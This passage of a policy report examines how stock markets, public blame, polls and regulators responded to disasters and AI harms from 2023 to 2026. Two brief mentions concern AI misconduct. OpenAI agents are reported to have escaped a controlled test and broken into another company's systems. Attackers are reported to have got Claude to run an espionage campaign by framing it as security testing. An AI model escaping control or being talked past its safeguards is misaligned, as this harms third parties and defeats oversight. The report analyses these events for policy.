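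Kalra and colleagues suggest that investors mark shares down further when they don't yet know how bad a disaster is, then correct the price as they learn more. That uncertainty could last longer after an AI incident whose cause is disputed than after a gas leak whose source was obvious from the start.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, shares of nuclear companies outside Japan regained part of their losses, while those of Japanese nuclear companies kept falling. *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) adjusted returns for market movements, company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. The table gives average cumulative abnormal returns for companies with nuclear plants, starting again from zero in the second period.

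| Country | Companies | First week | Following four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | −6.3% | +3.7% |
| Germany | 2 | −6.4% | +1.2% |
| United States | 17 | −3.2% | +1.3% |
| Japan | 9 | −9.9% | −15.3% |
| Japan without TEPCO, the plant's owner | 8 | −3.0% | −8.9% |

The American loss was not statistically significant, and the French and German losses were only weakly significant. Investors had more reason to keep selling shares in Japanese utilities, because nobody knew who would pay the victims. On 13 April, news broke that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask other utilities to contribute to the compensation. Shares in every nuclear utility in the sample except TEPCO fell that day. An industry-wide compensation fund after an AI disaster would give investors the same reason to sell shares in developers that had done nothing wrong.

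Recoveries are harder to establish than initial falls because, over longer periods, more unrelated news affects share prices. Heflin and Wallace also measured returns over 71 trading days, until the end of July 2010, and found an average loss of 0.9% among the offshore drillers. But the margin of error, calculated from their results, is about 12 percentage points either way, so the original 5.7% loss could have vanished or doubled without the study detecting the change.

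The same problem helps explain a dispute about Three Mile Island. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, used weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident. A standard event study showed a cumulative abnormal return of −87% for the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, and no persistent change for other utilities. When they allowed for the possibility that the accident had changed each company's β, even the owner no longer had a statistically significant loss. The published version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986), states that this result conflicts with those of Bowen and colleagues.

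The conflict is smaller than it looks. A loss of 87% over 60 weeks averages about 1.4% a week, and the owner's weekly returns after the accident had a standard deviation of 7.9%. The standard error of the average is about 1%, so a conventional test would not detect even this loss. A single fall of 5% among other nuclear utilities would average less than 0.1% a week and be impossible to detect. The owner told its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs, so it is hard to believe that it lost nothing. Bowen and colleagues' shorter window is better for detecting a sudden loss, but it gives little evidence about the following year.

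### Whether investors predicted the government's response

Rival companies' share prices can be a misleading forecast of legislation after a disaster, as they were after two oil spills. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, studied 25 oil companies other than Exxon for 15 trading days after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill. The companies' shares rose significantly relative to the market because petrol prices jumped and they still had petrol to sell, but Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After Deepwater Horizon, the most exposed rivals lost value, but Congress never passed a broad drilling reform.

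The Fukushima results have a similar weakness. French and German nuclear companies lost almost the same amount in the first week, but Germany went on to close all its reactors while France ran safety tests and kept its plants. The French company, EDF, depended more on nuclear power. It had 63,130 megawatts of nuclear capacity, while the two German companies had less than 18,000 between them and also owned coal and gas plants that could earn more once reactors closed. A small threat to EDF's reactors could therefore have lowered its share price as much as a severe restriction lowered the German companies' share prices.

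Ferstl and colleagues correctly took the lack of a significant reaction in the American market to mean that investors expected no major change in policy, and none came.

Investors may also expect the government to compensate an industry for new rules. Bowen and colleagues pointed out that a utility's shares might not fall if investors expected its regulator to make up the loss. Heflin and Wallace thought such compensation was plausible for oil companies, which already received generous tax breaks. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office put the effective tax rate on investments such as oil leases and drilling equipment at 9.2%, compared with 26.3% for all types of asset. If Congress restricted training runs but also gave developers government contracts and a cap on liability, their shares might barely move.

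Stock prices can also fail to reflect slow regulatory changes. Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat Three Mile Island as the start of a permanent increase in the intensity of American nuclear regulation. Price changes over a five-week window reflect only what investors expected at the time, and investors could not have foreseen every rule that followed.

### Applying the method to AI companies

Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal on 12 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. They report that the board reinstated him 11 days later. Because the loss did not follow an AI accident, it is not a sound estimate of what one would cost.

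Part of the loss might still reflect expected regulation, because the scandal strengthened support in Congress for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Measuring how the November 2026 computer outages affected Nvidia's stock would require separating their effect from those of the resignation, the midterm elections and a new Commerce Department rule on renting chips overseas. Researchers usually drop days with such confounding events, but doing so here might leave few days to analyze.

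A large AI disaster could also distort the market benchmark. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the stock market and all fall by 10%, while other share prices don't change. The market then falls by 3%, so if every share has a β of 1, AI shares have an abnormal return of only −7% and unaffected shares appear to gain 3%. A researcher could avoid this by comparing AI companies with an index that excludes them.

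The companies that matter most are harder to observe because several leading developers are private and others belong to much larger businesses. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so a ban that crippled its AI research might move its share price less than a quarter of weak ad sales. Funding rounds put a value on private companies, but these rounds happen months apart and involve a few investors who negotiate their own terms.

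Loans and bonds might be more informative than share prices. Ferstl and colleagues cite a study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, which found that after the Three Mile Island accident, investors demanded higher returns on bonds from all American electric utilities, especially those with nuclear plants. If lenders reacted this way to an AI disaster, data centres would become more expensive to finance, and frontier AI development could slow without any new law.

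Insurers could have the same effect by charging more or refusing to cover AI harms. Their experience with nuclear power suggests that whether they would do so depends on how much of the risk they carry. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss for insurers in the pool that covered American nuclear plants. According to Aktar, federal law limited liability to $660 million per reactor, and private insurance supplied only $160 million of that. Insurers with no such limit on their AI policies could lose more in a second disaster.

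Even a perfect measure of investors' expectations would measure expected profit, not how much AI development a government would stop. A moratorium on training could make a leading developer more valuable, because the developer could keep selling its existing model without paying for the next one or worrying that a competitor would overtake it. It would probably hurt Nvidia, which sells the chips for new training runs. If investors expected limits on deployment instead, both companies' share prices would probably fall, because the developer would have fewer customers and need fewer chips to serve them.

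## Experiments and polls on who is blamed when AI causes harm

Elected officials care about whom voters blame, so their reaction to an AI disaster would depend partly on whether voters blamed only the hospital that used a model or the nurse who trusted it, or also the company that built it. Psychologists have studied parts of this question using imagined accidents, mostly involving cars and benefit offices. Most of this work was done before AI agents were in wide use. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI, but seldom about who is to blame when it causes harm.

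### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage that followed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold a human responsible for what an automated system did, although that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The control room operators at Three Mile Island are one example.

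AI agents could put many office workers in that position. Suppose an employee has to review 300 of an agent's actions a day and approves one that deletes a hospital's records. The employee could not have checked each action properly, but their approval would be in the log.

### When driver and car both make mistakes

Elish chose her cases, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea by experiment. Its 786 participants, US residents recruited online in September 2017, read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a driver and a monitor whose job was to correct the driver's mistakes, and each role could be filled by a human or a machine. In one story, the driver was on a safe course and the monitor swerved the car into the pedestrian. In the other, the driver headed straight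 for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing.

Participants rated how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales of up to 100. The table combines the two ratings.

| What happened | Human's rating | Car's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human monitor swerved into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Car, as monitor, swerved into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Human drove at the pedestrian, car did not intervene | 78 | 53 |
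| Car drove at the pedestrian, human did not intervene | 73 | 57 |

When machines filled both roles and made the same two mistakes, each got a rating of about 68. The car's rating therefore fell by 11 to 15 points just because a human made the other mistake.

The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), reports five studies with widely varying results. When both made mistakes, the human was rated about 17 points higher than the car in each of the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points in the fourth, which presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people. The fifth used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000, and the gap was only 2.6 points, with both human and car rated between 66 and 70.

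That last gap is statistically significant but too small to matter much politically. Awad and Levine worry that the public will under-react to faulty automation because people blame the human. Their best sample gives little support for this, so a developer that expects its users to take the blame could be wrong.

The ratings for cases in which only the car or only the human made a mistake are more useful for the forecast. People blamed a car that swerved into a pedestrian about as much as a human who did the same. A model that exceeds its instructions when no person was careless resembles this case. A hospital that ignored a model's obvious errors is closer to the cases in which both the human and the car failed. But people also blame users who have no control. In the second study, passengers in a fully automated car got blame ratings of about 30.

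Regulation can follow even if the public blames users at first. Awad and Levine point out that before the 1960s people blamed drivers for car crashes, and manufacturers had little liability when occupants were hurt. Federal rules then made manufacturers design cars that protected people in a crash.

These experiments leave out the division of responsibility that matters most for frontier AI, between a model's developer and the organizations that deploy it. A hospital might use one company's model inside another company's software, and each of the three could blame the others. Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about its manufacturer, then combined the answers. Their stories included no separate deployer and no language model. They conjectured that results would be similar for doctors, judges and soldiers who work with machines.

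### From one system to the others

When one system fails, people can also blame unrelated systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on errors in public services. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had.

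Everyone then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 after the algorithm's failure and 4.84 after the person's, a fairly small gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was about as large in a representative sample of 300 Americans reading about a different failure, and among 202 people with a background in technology.

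Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to people's belief that AI systems are much alike. When they told participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common, the gap almost disappeared. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision in the second state. How much participants knew about AI made no difference.

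Algorithmic transference could help a government justify a moratorium on the whole industry. The judge in the 2010 drilling case refused to condemn every deepwater rig for one rig's failure, but voters might readily condemn all AI models for the failure of one. Rival developers would reply that their own models are different. The experiments suggest that this reply could work, but participants read it as a plain statement of fact, and after a disaster it would come from companies with a lot of money at stake.

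Promising human oversight might work even better. A human who checks a system's work may take some of the blame when it fails, and makes people more confident in the next system. After an AI disaster, a rule requiring a person to approve important decisions would therefore appeal to both companies and legislators. It would cost far less than halting training runs, and it might reassure the public even if that person could not realistically catch the errors.

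### The Tempe crash

Soon after the first experiments, a real crash involved both human and machine failures. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact without recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

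A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Before the indictment, Awad and Levine had noticed that the press concentrated on how distracted she was.

The criminal case against Vasquez seems to partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system is blamed for its failure. Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and the investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

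Uber soon reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state, and Uber stopped them everywhere else. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, with a much smaller programme. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor. The crash was only part of the reason, because the unit had been losing money heavily.

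The courts convicted the operator, Vasquez, years after the governor had stopped the company's tests. The governor did not need to settle who was most at fault before acting, which is a reason not to put much weight on small differences in blame ratings.

The restriction also applied only to Uber. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept testing in Arizona and started a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018. California's regulators likewise acted against only one company, Cruise, when they restricted its robotaxis in 2023. Distrust may well have spread to other self-driving cars, as algorithmic transference would predict, but Arizona did not ban them. However, one death is weak evidence of what would happen after sixty deaths. Uber had also built the software, run the tests and employed the operator, so it could not blame an outside deployer.

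### What Americans said in autumn 2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). After a disaster, a developer would have to defend itself to many people who already thought AI companies were careless.

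Most Americans also wanted AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September wanted to slow AI and very few wanted to stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

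In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, also from October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Although 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, 50% said it was good for them personally. This is another reason to expect more resistance to a ban on deployment than to a halt in frontier development.

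The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 57% in the ABC poll a few weeks later. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. Many of the people who call AI bad for society probably don't hold that opinion very firmly.

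Wording matters even more for a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause "until safety is proven", whereas only a handful of respondents in the CBS News poll wanted AI stopped. A pause sounds temporary, and few people object to proof of safety. But nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so the pause could last for years. Supporters of a moratorium would quote the Institute's poll, while AI companies would quote the one from CBS News.

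### Whether the summer's incidents changed opinion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. If incidents like this change public opinion, polls from that autumn should show some effect. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the incident, so the comparisons are rough.

The best available poll question is the Reuters/Ipsos one about AI's impact on society. The share of respondents who answered negatively rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, that rise is within the margin of error, which is nearly four points. The August poll also took place after the break-in, so the change doesn't measure the immediate effect. By September, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown,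 which could have worried people as much as the incident did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also repeats its questions, but its second survey ended on 19 July, too early to measure much of a reaction.

Similar questions from different pollsters show no clear rise in the share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters that asked about caution versus keeping ahead of countries like China.

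| Subject | Before the break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI development | 63% "too quickly" (Pew, February 2026); 71% too fast (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% "too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) |
| Caution or staying ahead | About 80% for a careful approach (Fox News, December 2025) | 73% for developing AI safely and responsibly (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) |

Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion on the speed, 75% said too quickly, so the AP-NORC figure could be a small decline, though the questions differ too much to be certain.

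Opinion about AI had shifted before without any disaster. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. But pessimism was still growing in a Quinnipiac University poll described in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In March 2026, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. So a pollster who found another rise in the autumn could not assume that the break-in had caused it.

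The gap between the parties may have changed more than the average. YouGov's survey at the start of June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The pollsters and wording differ, but a wider gap makes sense because President Trump argued against a slowdown in the months between the polls and called warnings about AI a "hoax". If a disaster divided the parties further, the overall numbers could stay the same while a bipartisan law became harder to pass.

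A deadly disaster might still change public opinion. The break-in killed nobody, and most people already wanted AI to slow down, which left fewer people to persuade. An event that killed dozens might strengthen existing worries, but most of these questions do not measure how strong those worries are.

### From an opinion to a vote

Americans have wanted slower AI development for years without getting it. In a 2023 survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. More than three years later, no federal law limited how capable a model a company could train.

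One reason is that people can tell a pollster they want AI to slow down and still vote on the price of food. Politicians also get little guidance from the polls on what to do. Voters in the Fox News survey split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party handled the issue better, so neither could count on winning votes with it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that federal policy would ensure appropriate use. People with such low expectations may not punish the government for failing to act.

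But competition with China seems to weaken the case for caution less than AI companies sometimes suggest. The Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos questions both offered staying ahead of other countries as the alternative to caution, and only about a fifth to a quarter of respondents chose it. A president who restricted frontier development after a disaster would start with more public support than Trump's position implies, at least until a Chinese company released a better model.

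The blame experiments have a different weakness, because participants read a single account of who did what. After a real disaster, the developer and the hospital would blame each other with the help of lawyers, lobbyists and friendly politicians, and the technical evidence might stay secret for months. Awad and Levine accept that opinion pieces and community leaders would shape the public's reaction to a real crash. A better experiment would give participants the rival accounts, tell them the downsides of a restriction, and ask a few weeks later whether they still supported it.

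## Laws and enforcement after AI harms, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, several AI harms led to orders, fines and new laws. The best known involved a data leak, one serious injury, a faked phone call and the suicides of teenagers, and none came near the scale of a major disaster. But unlike respondents in an experiment, officials had to decide whom to restrict and for how long.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

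On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the order took effect immediately and was to last until the company complied with privacy law. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

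The leak gave the Garante an occasion to act, but most of its objections were to problems that had existed since ChatGPT's launch. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that the service gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. The gap of only ten days between the leak and the Garante's action therefore makes the leak look more important than it was.

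In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. The company had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", which does not require asking permission first. The complaint about training data could have led to a restriction on development, but no condition required OpenAI to stop training or to delete a model it had already trained.

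ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). The suspension had lasted 29 days.

The fine took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million penalty, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court ruled that Italy lacked the authority to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company of breaking the law.

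No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by then, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Its author thinks the temporary ban achieved more than the fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks to get back into the country.

The Garante also blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, and that ban was still in place in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with European privacy law. OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video six days after the order against the company. The length of each ban seems to have depended more on the company's cooperation than on the harm its product had done.

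### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed them a video that ended at the car's first stop, before the dragging. The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the injury, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test driverless cars on public roads, citing both the danger and the missing footage.

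This restriction covered part of the technology's development. The car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under the passenger service permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned in its order that Cruise's test cars might have the same fault. An AI regulator could use that argument to extend a restriction from a company's released model to one it is still testing. However, the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirmed that Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board, so its engineers could keep improving the software.

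Two days after the suspension, Cruise also halted its driverless service outside California, where the state's order did not apply. It never regained its California permits. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It did not mention the injury, but the suspension must have made the investment look worse, because Cruise had spent 14 months without its main business while a rival kept growing.

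That rival, Waymo, kept its permits throughout. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. The suspension helped end one company's service, but robotaxis continued to spread.

California changed its general rules only in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that until then the DMV had no formal power short of suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, officials had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. They can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller service area. The same rules also gave the industry a new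 market by allowing driverless heavy trucks on California's roads.

### The cloned Biden voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls.

Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, released a ruling that AI voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, points out that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the restrictions that already applied to recorded messages, which generally include getting consent. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls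 illegal.

The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and illegal robocalls in November 2023, two months before the New Hampshire calls, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This early start is part of why the FCC could act quickly, and it fits Kingdon's account, in which disasters lead governments to adopt proposals that already exist.

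The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the calls under a 2009 law against falsifying caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that transmitted them, paid $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). Neither penalty applied to the company whose software had cloned the voice.

Even these measures have proved weak. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he was refusing to pay either the fine or the $22,500 a federal court had awarded to three voters. Also in June 2025, the Supreme Court decided in an unrelated case that trial courts hearing civil lawsuits do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law, so a judge could disagree with the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

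### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The girls and their families campaigned for a federal law, and President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, about 19 months after the school cases.

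The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not ban the software that makes the images.

The Take It Down Act is the clearest sign from these years that Congress and Trump can agree on a restriction related to AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Legislators could support it without limiting what any developer built, and few people wanted to defend nonconsensual intimate images. A limit on frontier development would have neither advantage. Even this bill needed two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but that Congress ended before the House voted on it.

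### Suicides linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

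Sixteen days after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their chatbots and protected children. The orders did not require the companies to change anything.

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to refer them to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. People harmed by a violation can sue.

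Newsom signed SB 243 more than 19 months after Setzer's death, but less than a year after the public learned of it from his mother's lawsuit. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, though Raine's death probably made it more urgent.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and similar behaviour. He thought the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors. So even though children had died and the cause was popular, he preferred rules on a product's design to a limit on who could use it.

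The companies made some larger changes themselves. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, a change SB 243 did not require. The lawsuits gave it a strong financial reason to do so. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's.

### An espionage campaign

Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. According to the company, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. The attackers got Claude to do this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. They succeeded in a few cases.

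This attack was the closest of these harms to the catastrophic risks people fear from frontier models, because the attackers relied on an AI model's general ability to carry out long technical tasks. It also drew the weakest official response. A House committee held a hearing in December, but no known order or law followed.

The circumstances made a strong reaction unlikely. Nobody died, the victims were mostly unnamed, and nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic. The company had discovered the campaign in mid-September, so it had two months to close the attackers' accounts and prepare its own version of events. The culprit was also a foreign government, which gave American officials a reason to want better AI defences.

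### What the measures restricted

The table pairs each harm with a binding measure that followed it. New Jersey enacted a deepfake law in April 2025, before the measure listed for the deepfakes, and New York enacted a law on AI companions that May, before the measure listed for the suicides. The table leaves out the FTC's inquiry because an order to supply information does not restrict a product.

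| Harm | Binding measure | Delay | Target | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | Garante's order | 10 days | Use of Italians' data by OpenAI | Ended after 29 days; the later fine annulled |
| Pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi, October 2023 | Permit suspension in California | 22 days | Cruise's driverless service and driverless tests | Permits never restored; robotaxi business closed |
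| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | FCC ruling | 18 days | Callers who use AI voices | Trial courts free to disagree with it |
| Sexual deepfakes of pupils, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | About 19 months | People who publish the images, and platforms | Removal duty in force since May |
| Suicide of a Character.AI user, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 593 days | Design of companion chatbots | In force since January |
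| AI-run espionage, reported November 2025 | None known | – | – | – |

Each measure applied to a use of AI, a type of content, a permit or a product's design. None stopped a company from training a more capable general-purpose model. Cruise's suspension came closest because it barred driverless road tests, but the company could still develop its software.

How quickly governments responded depended heavily on whether officials already had the power to act. The Garante relied on the EU's privacy law, the DMV on its permits, and the FCC on a law from 1991, and all three acted within about three weeks. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and SB 243 needed legislative votes and took more than a year and a half. The United States required no permit like the DMV's for training frontier models, so halting training after a disaster would require either a new law or a president willing to stretch an emergency power.

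European regulators stopped some AI training in 2024, although no disaster prompted them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Ireland's data protection authority got Meta to pause its plans in June to train language models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed nearly a year later, only after giving users better notice and easier ways to object. In August 2024 the same authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

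These restrictions covered a source of data, and both companies could keep training on everything else, but they show that a regulator can interfere with training when an existing law gives it a reason to. If a disaster revealed that a developer had obtained its training data illegally, European authorities might use that violation to restrict the developer's next model, even if the violation had little to do with the disaster.

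### The Grok images

A later scandal is a test of this pattern. In the last days of 2025 and the first days of 2026, users of X prompted Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok produced these images on a huge scale and posted many of them publicly. The company at fault, xAI, had trained the model, offered it to the public and had close ties to X, so it could blame nobody except its users.

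Governments in several countries reacted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in photographs. Malaysia restored access before the end of January and Indonesia on 1 February, after assurances from the company.

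More countries were involved than in the earlier cases, but the blocks lasted only weeks and again targeted a product. Officials did not need to restrict the training of later Grok models because the company could change the feature that caused the outrage, so the case is weak evidence about how governments would react to a failure that no filter could fix.

### Frontier laws that no disaster prompted

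While these harms were leading to rules on products, legislators in California and New York were writing laws about frontier models in response to warnings about future catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

California's Senate Bill 1047 came closest to controlling frontier AI development. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

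Newsom argued that the bill judged models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. A disaster would provide some of that evidence. The bill needed only his signature to become law, so enacting it would not have required a complete change in state politics.

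A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban in negotiations. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

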